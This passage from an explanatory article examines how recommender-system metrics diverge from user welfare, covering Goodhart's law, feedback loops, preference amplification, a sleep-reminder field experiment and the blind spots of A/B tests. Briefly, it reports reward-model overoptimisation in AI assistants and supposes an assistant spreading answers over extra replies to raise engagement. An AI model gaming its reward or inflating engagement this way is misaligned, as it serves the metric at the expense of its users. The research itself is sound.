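They also offer a rough rule for thick-tailed errors. If r is the correlation between the metric and the goal across all options, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share than

√(1/r² − 1)

If a metric has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selection is safe down to about the top 49% of options. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. A company that launches a tenth of its ideas would need a correlation of about 0.995, and selecting the top 1% safely would take 0.99995. These limits depend heavily on the shape of the error. With bell-curve errors and a correlation of 0.99, selection is estimated to be safe down to about one option in 50 billion.

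It isn't clear which case applies to recommenders. A score that adds up weighted probabilities, like the one Meta published for Explore, has a maximum, so its errors can't strictly be heavy-tailed. But the errors in the thumbnail example also have a maximum, and they still ruin strict selection. Kwa and his co-authors similarly treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it can be large enough and follows a heavy-tailed pattern over its range.

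There is some direct evidence from AI assistants, which developers often train with a reward model, a program that learns from human ratings to score answers. Kwa and colleagues examined how two fairly small, openly available reward models scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Most results were consistent with light tails, one was ambiguous, and the search found no extreme scores. However, they couldn't search every possible text, and the reward models behind current assistants may behave differently.

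*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported that true performance eventually fell under heavy optimisation. If the reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality, the answers should have kept improving. Kwa and his co-authors think the errors probably aren't independent. The features that lead a reward model to overrate an answer may also make the answer worse.

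A metric's errors can cause trouble if they depend on a video's true quality, even when they follow a bell curve and average zero. Suppose a recommender scores excellent and terrible videos accurately but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go mostly to mediocre videos that it overrates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a formal account of Goodhart's law that doesn't assume the errors are independent of quality. For recommenders, this dependence may be a bigger concern than the shape of the error distribution's tail, since people who make weak videos have more reason to use misleading thumbnails.

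### Why behaviour is an incomplete measure

Clicks and watch time record what users choose to do, which can differ from what they want. Economists call inferring wants from choices revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all of them might be glad of a refill, or might wish the host would take the bowl away.

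Their model gives each user two selves, one impulsive and one considered. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self also decides whether to open the app, and it can predict how the impulsive self will behave. The model treats the considered self's preferences as what the user really wants.

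Three properties of the content determine what happens:

- p, its "moreishness", is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self continue.
- q, its "span", is the probability after each item that the considered self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.

Each item also takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere, worth W. On average, the considered self wants 1/(1 − q) items, after which the impulsive self keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p). The expected length of a session and its value to the user are therefore

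Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5, q is 0.9 and p is zero. The user watches 10 items and gets a utility of 5. If one team makes the content more moreish, raising p to 0.8, sessions grow to 14 items and utility falls to 1. If another team instead finds content that holds the considered self's interest for longer, raising q to about 0.93, sessions also grow to 14 items, but utility rises to 7. An A/B test that measured only session length would show the same gain for both changes.

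If the first team continues, the user's utility reaches zero when p is about 0.83 and sessions last 15 items. After any further increase, a visit is no longer worth the time, so the user stops coming and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. The company would see its metric improve steadily until the user suddenly left.

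Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that appeals to the impulsive self may also be more valuable. Suppose v rises by 0.04 for every increase of 0.1 in p, with the other numbers unchanged. Utility then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from zero to 0.5, and falls after that. Sessions are longest, at nearly 19 items, when p is about 0.9, but utility is back to zero by then. Utility also rises and then falls in the resource model, but here the cause is a conflict within one person.

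Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the most engaging content can differ from the content with the most utility for only two reasons. The most engaging content may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span but less value per item. A series of instructional videos has the second problem if one short video would have been enough. An assistant that spread a simple answer over several replies would have it too.

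Engagement is a good guide to user utility when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose every item's value is within 0.05 of 1.5, its moreishness, p, is never above 0.1, and the best session for the user lasts 10 items. By the paper's formula, maximising engagement then lowers the user's utility by at most about 1.2, out of about 5. A platform can't check these conditions from session lengths alone, but it could ask people how long they had meant to stay.

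The platform in this model wants to help its users, so the harm doesn't depend on greed. The model also optimistically assumes that users know, on average, what a visit will be worth. People who overestimate that value could keep returning to an app that makes them worse off. Habits that grow stronger with use, which the model leaves out, would make users less likely to leave and their losses larger.

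Engagement can mislead even when users have no inner conflict, because a click doesn't show how much the user valued the item. Suppose 80% of a film service's users prefer popular films and 20% prefer niche ones. Mainstream users click on a popular film 70% of the time and a niche film 10% of the time. Niche fans click on a popular film 60% of the time and a niche film 70% of the time, but they value a niche film at 5 and a popular film at only 1.

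For a new user, a popular film has an expected click rate of 68% and a niche film 22%, so the service recommends the popular film. A niche fan clicks on it most of the time, so her clicks look much like everyone else's. Switching her to niche films would raise her clicks by only a sixth but would raise the value she gets from each recommendation almost sixfold, from 0.6 to 3.5.

If the service keeps recommending popular films, a niche fan misses more than four-fifths of the value she could have had. Showing new users a popular film and a niche film side by side would help the service tell niche fans from other users. It would probably lose few clicks, because users who don't want the niche film could still choose the popular one.

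## How does a recommender reinforce its own bias when it is retrained?

If a film service never shows niche films to someone who likes them, it gets no evidence that she would have preferred them. When the company retrains the model on her clicks, it is training on her responses to what the model chose to show her. This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape the recommender's next training data. A small bias can therefore persist or grow even if engineers never propose another revision.

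### One bias over eight retrainings

Suppose a service shows two equally good videos, A and B, one above the other. Whichever is on top gets clicks from 12% of viewers, and the one below from 6%. The recommender varies the order, and by chance it has put A on top 51% of the time. A's average click rate is then 9.06% and B's is 8.94%. The model doesn't correct for position, so after retraining it predicts a slightly higher click rate for A and puts A on top slightly more often.

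How much more often A is on top depends on how strongly the ranking responds to a difference in predicted clicks. Suppose the odds of A being on top equal the ratio of the two click rates raised to the sixth power. The ratio of 9.06 to 8.94, raised to that power, is about 1.08, so A is now on top 52% of the time. Each retraining repeats the calculation with new data.

| Retrainings | A on top | A's click rate | B's click rate |
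|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 54% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 65% | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 90% | 11.4% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 98% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

The loop settles at this level. A now appears almost twice as attractive as B, although the videos are equally good. Meta retrains the Explore models every hour, so eight retrainings could take only eight hours, but any older data in the training set would slow the change.

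If the exponent were 1.5 instead of 6, each retraining would halve A's lead until almost none was left. In this example, the lead grows only if the exponent is above 3. Retraining a model on responses to its own choices therefore amplifies a bias only if the ranking is sensitive enough to small differences.

The loop can also favour the worse video. Suppose B gets 10% more clicks than A in either position. If A starts on top 70% of the time, perhaps because the service added it first, A still ends up on top about 96% of the time. If A starts on top only 60% of the time, B overtakes it.

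Engineers can break this loop by comparing the two videos' click rates in the same position, which works because both videos appear in both positions. This comparison doesn't help with a video that the recommender hardly ever shows.

### What the training data leave out

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) models a recommender that underestimates how much a group of users likes one kind of video. Because it rarely shows those videos, it collects little evidence that the estimate is wrong. The model also includes a cost of changing the recommendations, which represents retraining costs, engineering obstacles or approval rules. The company makes a change only if the expected gain exceeds this cost.

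Suppose these users would watch the most if sports made up 90% of their feed, but the recommender's estimate is 50%, and the feed is set to match. In the simplest version of the model, the amount they watch is 1 minus the square of the gap between the feed's share of sports and the best share, so here it is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Ordinary data move the estimate a fifth of the way towards the truth, to 58%. On that estimate, changing the feed from 50% to 58% would raise viewing by only 0.08² = 0.0064. If a change has to raise viewing by more than 0.01 to be worth making, the feed stays as it is. Luo and colleagues call this range of small corrections the "inaction zone".

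Suppose the company shows extra sports videos for a week. The responses are more informative and move the estimate halfway to the truth, to 70%. The expected gain is now 0.2² = 0.04, so the company changes the feed, and viewing stays at 0.96 after the extra videos end.

The bias in this model doesn't grow, but without the extra videos nothing would correct it. An AI assistant trained on users' ratings could have a similar problem, because nobody rates the answers it didn't give. The model simplifies reality by including only one round of ordinary data. In a real system, small corrections might add up over many retrainings until they justified a change.

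### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

Luo and colleagues tested the idea in a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which had more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities had recorded videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed, so it directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the app showed them in a day.

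The researchers compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the bonus with 100,000 who were not. A reminder reached 18.5% of the first group and 2.3% of the second. During the campaign, the eligible group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more time overall.

Those averages include the many eligible users who never received a reminder. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw one because of the bonus. But they calculated that percentage from an average that includes people who rarely use the app at night, so it probably exaggerates how much late-night viewers changed their habits.

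Late-night use was still 6.9% higher a week after the bonus ended and 3.6% higher after eight weeks. Total use stayed between 0.8% and 1.0% higher for six weeks, although several of those weekly estimates were only marginally significant. After that, the two groups' total use no longer differed detectably.

The content of the feeds also changed:

| Category | Share of feed without the bonus | Relative change, campaign week | Relative change, next eight weeks |
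|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.8% | −1.3% |
| Cars | 2.33% | −1.5% | −1.8% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% | −2.4% |

These changes were small. Games, for example, rose from 3.92% to about 4.07% of the feed. But share tended to shift toward categories that, before the experiment, had appeared especially often in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos.

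Luo and colleagues conclude that people's responses to the reminders changed what the recommender later showed them. The researchers inferred this from the feeds because they couldn't observe the model's updates.

They also found evidence that the reminders hadn't simply worked as advertisements for celebrity content. Advertising should have made people more willing to play recommended videos mainly in related categories, but people played a larger share of recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. The reminders also don't seem to have made people fonder of the platform in general, since viewing of live streams, which the bonus didn't affect, stayed the same.

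Some results fit the explanation less well. If the recommender had mainly learned that users were interested in celebrities, celebrity videos should have gained more than games, but they gained much less. The ranking also depends on the time of day, so people who stayed up later may have seen more games only because the recommender shows more of them at night. Under the theory, the response should also be largest among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed this pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

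The measured effect could also be smaller than the true effect. The platform trains shared parts of its model on everyone's behaviour, so responses from eligible users may have changed the comparison group's feeds too.

Random assignment makes it fairly clear that a brief change in exposure altered feeds and behaviour for weeks. Whether this was drift depends on whose goal we judge it by. The recommender may have corrected an underestimate of what people enjoyed, and the platform gained engagement. But the campaign's stated purpose was to reduce late-night use, which rose instead. The researchers didn't measure sleep or well-being, so they can't tell whether the extra viewing made anyone worse off.

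### When users' tastes change

The discussion so far has assumed that users' tastes stay fixed while the data about them changes. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by Facebook researchers, studies what happens when people come to like the recommended content more. It calls the resulting narrowing of interests "preference amplification".

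In the model, each item has a score that reflects how well its features match the user's estimated tastes. A score of zero means a predicted 50% chance that she will like the item. The model includes the assumption that recommendations reinforce her existing leanings, so her true chance of liking an item is a little higher than predicted when the score is positive and a little lower when it is negative. This effect fades for items she already has a firm opinion about.

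Suppose a recommender predicts a 62% chance that a user will like an item, and she is the least impressionable kind of user in the paper's simulations. By the paper's formula, her true chance of liking it is 69%. If the company retrains the model to predict 69%, the formula then gives a true chance of 75%, so the new prediction is also too low. After another retraining, the true chance is 79%. For an item that starts with a prediction of 38%, the true chance is 31% at first, then falls to 25% and 21% with the same retraining.

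Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process never settles as long as the items are varied enough and the user starts with some preferences. The recommender's estimates of her preferences become stronger at every step.

An earlier paper, *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang and colleagues, 2019), modelled a similar process but assumed that items are unrelated and that the system recommends every item infinitely often. Kalimeris and colleagues dropped both assumptions, because in most recommenders a click on one video also raises the scores of similar ones. A preference can then spread from the items a user has seen to others like them.

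In simulations with 100,000 artificial items and with real ratings of films and songs, the predicted chances moved towards 0 or 1, and the recommendations became concentrated on items that matched the user's initial tastes. In one simulation, the users' initial tastes already leaned towards a small share of problematic items. The probability of recommending one kept rising even when only 0.1% of items were problematic, because ordinary items that suited the same tastes led the recommender to them.

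These results depend on the assumption that users are slightly inclined to reinforce their own opinions, which Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) state in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, a shorter account of the same work. The mathematics shows the effects of that inclination but doesn't measure how strong it is in real people.

In one test on real users, Facebook selected people for whom videos with borderline nudity made up more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For about 37,000 of them, it multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and it left the scores unchanged for a similar group. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less of this content than the second, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that the recommender had been showing some people so many of these videos that it reduced their engagement.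 But the test didn't show that a feedback loop had caused the excess, or that anyone's tastes had changed.

### A loop that settles

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each user has an inherent taste, toward which her current taste is repeatedly pulled back. After each choice, her new taste is a weighted average of her current taste, her inherent taste and the item she chose. In the main experiments, the weights for a harmless item are 35%, 15% and 50%, respectively.

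A user's taste can be represented as a position on a line, with her inherent taste at 0 and the recommended items at 1. If she accepts every recommendation, her taste moves to 0.5, then 0.68, then 0.74, and settles at about 0.77. If her inherent taste had a stronger pull, her taste would settle closer to 0.

In the full model, her choices also depend on her current taste. The proof that her taste settles applies when a shift in taste changes her choices only slightly. This condition resembles the one in the two-video example, where the loop died out because the response was weak.

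A feedback loop that settles can still do harm. Chee and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among the 100 most-rated films in each of five genres, with initial tastes estimated from real ratings. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in a category such as violence or drug use. The recommender never suggested a harmful film, but users who rejected its suggestion could choose one themselves. Repeatedly recommending harmless action films could therefore do harm indirectly, by moving a user's taste closer to very violent ones.

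The table compares three ways to choose recommendations, once tastes have settled.

| Recommendations based on | Action: accepted | Action: harmful choice | Sci-fi: accepted | Sci-fi: harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tastes | 77.8% | 7.1% | 74.9% | 5.4% |
| Latest tastes, updated repeatedly | 77.4% | 7.0% | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Predicted effect on future tastes | 81.0% | 5.5% | 81.2% | 3.7% |

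Repeated updating, the closest of the three to ordinary retraining, did about as well as relying on the original tastes in these two genres and somewhat better in the other three. But at each update, the recommender treats the user's current taste as fixed. If it were fixed, recommending the films she is most likely to click would also be the best way to keep her from choosing a harmful film elsewhere, so the recommender makes the same suggestions whether or not its objective includes a penalty for harm. Chee and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large if harm counts heavily enough.

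The advantage of predicting future tastes varied by genre. For fantasy films, repeated updating led to harmful choices just as rarely as predicting future tastes did, at a rate of 3.4%. The paper's headline improvement of up to 77% is relative to random recommendations, so it is a poor guide to the gain over an ordinary recommender. The researchers had to simulate every reaction, because they couldn't tell from past ratings how people would have responded to other films.

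The two models give different results largely because only one includes a tendency for users to return to an inherent taste. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the rise in late-night use shrank by about three-quarters over eight weeks, which is some evidence that such effects fade. But that followed a single short campaign, whereas a biased ranking would keep influencing users after each retraining. A more direct test would be to stop recommending one category to some heavy viewers and measure whether their interest in it returns to its earlier level.

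It is also debatable whether a change in taste is a loss. Chee and colleagues cite Carroll and others, who argue that shifting people's preferences through recommendations can amount to manipulation. Yet someone who comes to love jazz through a playlist may be grateful for it. Asking users afterwards doesn't fully settle the matter, because a recommender that changed their tastes may also have changed the standards they judge the result by.

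### When creators follow the ranking

Creators can strengthen a bias by changing what is available to recommend. Suppose half the videos on a service have loud thumbnails. The ranking brings those videos an average of 1,100 views each, compared with 1,000 for videos with plain thumbnails. Every month, a tenth of the creators still using plain thumbnails switch to loud ones. After a year, about 86% of the videos have loud thumbnails, even though nobody has changed the ranking.

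If total viewing stays the same, the average video still gets 1,050 views, so creators as a group have gained no views. Viewers who prefer plain thumbnails have fewer videos to choose from. The recommender also collects less data about who those viewers are, which makes its next predictions for them less accurate.

This change could be hard to undo. If engineers removed the advantage of loud thumbnails, both kinds of video would get the same number of views, and creators would have no particular reason to switch back. To restore the earlier mix, the company might have to favour plain thumbnails for a while.

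These numbers are invented, and an ordinary A/B test can't measure the real ones, because both groups of viewers choose from the same videos. A company could learn more by changing the ranking in only some countries or languages and comparing what creators there make afterward with what creators elsewhere make. Some creators would probably not adopt the popular style, because they or their audiences dislike it.

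### Users who resist

Users can also weaken the loop by clicking less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who notice their opinions shifting and respond by consuming less of what the platform recommends. In the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, by contrast, a user's preferences shift whether or not she clicks.

Suppose opinions on an issue range from −1 to 1. A user starts at 0, and the platform keeps recommending content at 1. Each time she clicks, her new opinion is 0.3 times her original opinion, plus 0.3 times her current one, plus 0.4 times the position of the content. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at about 0.57.

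Now suppose she halves her probability of clicking whenever her opinion is at least 0.5 away from where it started. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that a user who follows such a rule will almost certainly stop clicking in the long run, if constant clicking would have taken her opinion past the rule's limit. Without the recommended content, her opinion returns to 0.

Friends make this defence less effective. Suppose the middle term is her friends' average opinion instead of her own, and her friends also start at 0 but click on everything. Their opinions settle at 0.57. Even after she stops clicking, their influence keeps her opinion at about 0.29, half the shift she was trying to avoid.

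Resisting also means giving up content she would have enjoyed. In the model, her satisfaction is a weighted average of how often she clicks and how little her opinion has moved. In the example without friends, constant clicking is better for her in the long run if clicking gets more than about 36% of the weight, and resisting is better if it gets less.

The rule may be hard to follow when a person's opinion changes gradually, because she has to remember her original opinion and notice how far she has moved from it. Under the rule, she also can never click more again, even after her opinion has recovered.

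The proofs assume that the platform keeps recommending the same content, but a real recommender would retrain and might find something else she clicks on. If it didn't, her resistance would protect her but wouldn't correct the recommender, which would still train mainly on people who kept clicking.

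## Why do the metrics still look good while the goal suffers?

Companies test most revisions before launching them. A worsening recommender can pass nearly all of these tests, even when the engineers make no mistakes.

### Tests that end too soon

Most harm to users takes longer to appear than a test lasts. Participants in the workshop run by Sigerson and colleagues said tests typically last between three days and three months, and a survey of 13 organisations found that most experiments run for two weeks or less. Social media companies can sometimes finish a test in under a week, while travel sites run theirs for longer because people rarely book trips.

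A test lasting a week or two can measure clicks but is often too short to show whether people keep coming back. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%. A change that will eventually reduce daily users by 1% would then show a loss of less than 0.3% after two weeks. Subscriptions add more delay, because someone who loses interest on the third day may not cancel until the next monthly payment.

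Some metrics rise because the recommendations have become worse. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) describes a bug that badly damaged Bing's search results during a test. People had to search more often to find what they wanted, so queries per user went up. One of Bing's long-term goals was a larger share of all searches, and on that measure the bug looked like a success. Over a longer period, people would have switched to another search engine. Clickbait works similarly if readers click during the test and stop trusting the recommendations afterwards.

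### Losses too small to detect

A longer test doesn't help if the loss is smaller than the random variation between the two groups. The rule that each group needs 16 × σ² / δ² users comes from the size of that variation. With n users in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error, or typical chance error, of

SE = σ × √(2/n)

Analysts usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A revision with no effect produces a difference that large only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of reaching the threshold, the true effect δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × σ × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

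n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² / δ² ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

Suppose people spend an average of 20 minutes a day on videos they are glad to have watched, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. Detecting a loss of 0.1%, just over a second a day, takes 16 million users per group, as in the earlier survey example. Jannach and Jugovac note that even a 0.5% change in revenue or retention can take millions of users to detect.

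With one million users per group, the test would show a statistically significant loss only about 10% of the time, so a guardrail that blocks only significant losses would let through about nine out of ten such revisions. About 24% of the time, the group with the worse recommendations would appear to have more worthwhile minutes. The analysts could correctly report that they had found no significant harm, but a manager could easily take this to mean there was no harm.

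### A reference point that moves

Twenty revisions that each cause a 0.1% loss add up to a loss of about 2%. The company could detect that total with only 40,000 users per group if it still had the original version for comparison. But an ordinary A/B test compares the twentieth revision with the nineteenth, so it can reveal only the last 0.1%.

The moving reference point can also make a repair look like progress. Suppose a series of small losses lowers the value of the recommendations from 100 to 95, and then a new team raises it to 99. The team can correctly report a gain of 4.2%, although users are still worse off than at the start.

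Jannach and Jugovac found that reported gains depend heavily on the system used for comparison. For similar-item recommendations at eBay, the reported gain was 6% in revenue in one test and almost 500% in the value of goods bought through one part of the site in an earlier test. They suggest that gains as large as the second are possible only in certain circumstances, such as when the existing method works badly.

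A company could instead compare this year's figures with last year's, but competitors, advertising and the mix of users will also have changed. A holdout avoids this problem. However, Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies often keep updating the new version during a long experiment, which makes it hard to tell which update caused the result.

### Adding up the winners

The company could also add up the results of its twenty tests. With one million users per group in each test, the estimated total would be around −2%, with a standard error of about 0.6%, which is clear evidence of a loss. This works only if the test results didn't influence which revisions the company launched.

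Teams usually use the same experiment results to choose which changes to launch and to add up their gains. Changes that measured well by luck are more likely to be chosen, which inflates the total, a problem known as the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025), a later paper on experiment design, describes a correction that Lee and Shen proposed in *Winner's Curse* (2018).

If a company tests 1,000 revisions that have no effect on clicks, about 25 will still show a significant increase by chance. If the standard error is 0.14%, those 25 will have an average measured gain of about 0.33%. The company would then report a total gain of around 8% when the true gain was zero.

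In practice, some revisions work. If the true effects vary as widely as the measurement errors, and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the true total is about half the reported total. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), an Amazon paper, warns that inflated totals can lead a company to give resources to the wrong teams. It proposes combining each result with prior beliefs about how large the effects of revisions usually are, which removes the bias only if those beliefs are accurate.

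The same luck can hide damage to the goal, because chance differences between test groups tend to move clicks and worthwhile minutes together. Suppose the twenty harmful revisions had no real effect on clicks, and the company launched them because each test happened to show a gain in clicks. If the chance errors in clicks and worthwhile minutes have a correlation of 0.5, the twenty tests will show a total loss in worthwhile minutes of only about 0.9% on average, instead of the true 2%. The standard error is 0.6%, so a measured loss of 0.9% could easily be due to chance.

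One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two sets, then choose the winners using one set and estimate their effects using the other. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) uses a split like this to compare launch rules. Without the split, a rule that relies on a chance correlation can look good on past experiments and then do badly on new ones.

Adding up the gains each team reports can also overstate the total improvement, because one team's gain may be another's loss. Jannach and Jugovac describe a revision to Google News that raised the click rate on recommended stories by around 30% among relatively active readers. Other parts of the page lost clicks as a result, and the site as a whole got no more clicks than before.

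### Outcomes that barely register

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes, such as well-being and political polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A shift of 0.05 would take an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. A survey would need about 6,400 people per group to detect that shift reliably, and about 160,000 per group to detect a shift of 0.01.

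These estimates come from relatively large changes. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major revision meant to promote "meaningful social interaction", and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the revision and people kept off it for six months. If half the respondents were in each group, the survey could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.018 standard deviations. A routine change to one weight would presumably have a much smaller effect.

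It is hard to produce a measurable change even in users' satisfaction with the product itself. An internal Facebook document described measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Narrower survey questions are better at detecting the effects of a product change. When Instagram hid like counts on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, although general well-being didn't change.

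A test that finds no effect on well-being is therefore weak evidence that a revision is harmless. Suppose 100 revisions each lower well-being by 0.005 standard deviations. Together they would move an average person from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 31st, but a company would need 640,000 survey answers per group to detect the effect of any single revision. Nobody has shown that real revisions add up this way, but tests of single revisions couldn't rule it out.

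An average can also hide serious harm to a small share of users. Diet videos may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. If a revision lowers well-being by 0.1 standard deviations for a tenth of users and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by only 0.01. To detect this loss, researchers would need to survey about 160,000 people per group from the whole population, or about 1,600 per group if they knew which tenth to survey. But they might not know, and some platforms report that most revisions affect different kinds of users about equally.

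Comparing users who receive a revision with users who don't can miss effects that reach both groups. Suppose half of users receive a revision that makes them write 10% more hostile comments, and everyone reads comments from both halves. Both groups will then read about 5% more hostile comments, so comparing what they read shows no difference. When the company launches the revision to everyone, the increase doubles to 10%. Comparing users also misses effects on news publishers and other creators, as in the example of loud thumbnails.

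### The people a test misses

A/B tests give too much weight to people who use a product often. In *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) give the example of a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test includes all 100 heavy users but only about 50 light ones, so heavy users make up about two-thirds of the test but half of the population.

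A short test can make a harmful revision look beneficial because it misses many light users. Suppose a service has equal numbers of heavy and light users, and a revision raises heavy users' satisfaction by 2 points but lowers light users' by 3, an average loss of 0.5 points. If light users visit once every 20 days on average, about half of them will appear during a two-week test, along with all the heavy users. Among the users who appear, satisfaction rises by about 0.3 points on average.

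Wang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, doubling the length of the test only halves the bias. They also propose a correction that estimates the bias by leaving out one day of data at a time. In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, it reduced the average error from 0.022 to about −0.002. When the simulation also included a novelty effect (a stronger initial response to the change), an error of 0.013 remained.

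The correction assumes that the revision doesn't affect how often people visit. Wang and colleagues say this holds for most experiments they have seen, but it fails if the recommendations are driving people away.

People who have left a service are missing from its metrics. Suppose 800 users rate a service 8 out of 10 and 200 rate it 4, for an average of 7.2. A series of revisions then lowers everyone's rating by half a point, and the 200 unhappy users leave. The remaining 800 give an average rating of 7.5, so satisfaction appears to have risen even though every user's experience got worse. The service's operators would notice if a test lost a fifth of its users, but people may leave gradually or after the test has ended. The next test then draws both of its groups from the users who stayed.

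### How a successful test can lead to fewer users

A revision to a recommendation system can improve both quality and retention in a test and still leave the company with fewer users. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows how this can happen, using a model in which people continually join and leave.

In each period, which could be a month, a fixed number of new users arrive. The recommender can distinguish two segments, high and low. It can't see a second trait, e, which makes some users more loyal than others for reasons such as their job or personality. At the end of each period, a user leaves for good with probability

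(1 − q) × (1 − e)

where q is the quality of the recommendations for that user's segment, measured for instance by how often people watch what the system suggests. The trait e is 3/4 for loyal users and 1/4 for others. Under the existing algorithm, q is 3/4 in the high segment and 1/4 in the low one. A parameter, α, sets how common each combination is. When α is 1/4, all four combinations are equally common among new users.

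Suppose 1,000 people join in each period, 250 of each type. A loyal user in the high segment leaves with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the number of such users stops changing at 250 × 16 = 4,000, when 250 join and 250 leave in each period. The other types settle at lower numbers, and the service has 7,111 users in total, three-quarters of them in the high segment. Their average quality is 0.625, and 1,000 of them leave in each period, a churn rate of 14.1%.

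A developer now tests an algorithm that raises quality in the low segment from 1/4 to 7/16, or by 75%. In the high segment, quality falls from 3/4 to 45/64, or by about 6%. In a test lasting one period, average quality rises to 0.637 and churn falls to 13.6%. The company launches the algorithm to everyone, with these results:

| Time | High segment | Low segment | All users | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
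| Before the change | 5,333 | 1,778 | 7,111 | 0.625 |
| During the first period | 5,333 | 1,778 | 7,111 | 0.637 |
| After 2 periods | 5,160 | 1,993 | 7,152 | 0.629 |
| After 7 periods | 4,895 | 2,213 | 7,109 | 0.620 |
| After 24 periods | 4,591 | 2,359 | 6,950 | 0.613 |
| In the long run | 4,491 | 2,370 | 6,862 | 0.611 |

The number of users grows for two periods and doesn't fall below its original level until the seventh. It settles about 3.5% lower, and average quality also ends up below where it started.

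The test is misleading because it counts every departure equally. In the first period, the new algorithm keeps 125 users in the low segment who would otherwise have left and loses 94 more from the high segment, for a net gain of 31. But the 125 will stay for fewer than five more periods on average, while the 94 would have stayed for about nine even under the new algorithm. In the long run, the low segment therefore gains about 590 users and the high segment loses about 840.

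The gain in the low segment is large and appears quickly, because users there come and go so fast that the segment soon reaches its new size. The loss in the high segment is a small percentage of a much larger group, and it builds up over many periods.

Under Ma's formulas, with these values of α and high-segment quality, the revision passes the test if it raises quality in the low segment above about 0.39, but it increases the number of users in the long run only if it raises that quality above 0.49. A revision that leaves low-segment quality between those two values passes the test even though the service ends up with fewer users.

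The error can also go the other way. If an algorithm raised high-segment quality to 0.77 and lowered low-segment quality to 0.15, both test metrics would get worse, but the number of users would eventually be 3.6% higher. Ma also proves that quality and the number of users always move in the same direction in the long run. So the problem here is that the company measured quality while the old mix of users was still in place, not that it chose a bad metric.

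Ma presents the model as a theoretical result, without data from a real service. It assumes that people can join and leave freely and are more likely to leave when quality is poor, so it doesn't apply to a company's internal recommender or to a monopoly whose users have nowhere else to go. It also suits mature services better than ones still growing fast. Ma measures success by the number of users, whereas a company that cares about revenue might be content to lose unprofitable ones.

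A real service might also revise its algorithm so often that it never reaches a steady state. Ma leaves open whether a developer could put off the decline indefinitely by continuing to launch revisions with short-term benefits.

The developer in the example could have caught the problem by looking at each segment separately, because the drop in the high segment's quality is visible from the first day. But to decide whether that drop outweighed the larger gain in the low segment, she would have needed information about future departures, which the test doesn't provide.

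### The surrogate paradox

In Ma's example, churn during the test serves as a surrogate, a short-run measure that stands in for a long-run effect, but it indicates the wrong direction for that effect. Medical statisticians call a more general version of this problem the surrogate paradox. It occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though a better surrogate generally goes with a better outcome.

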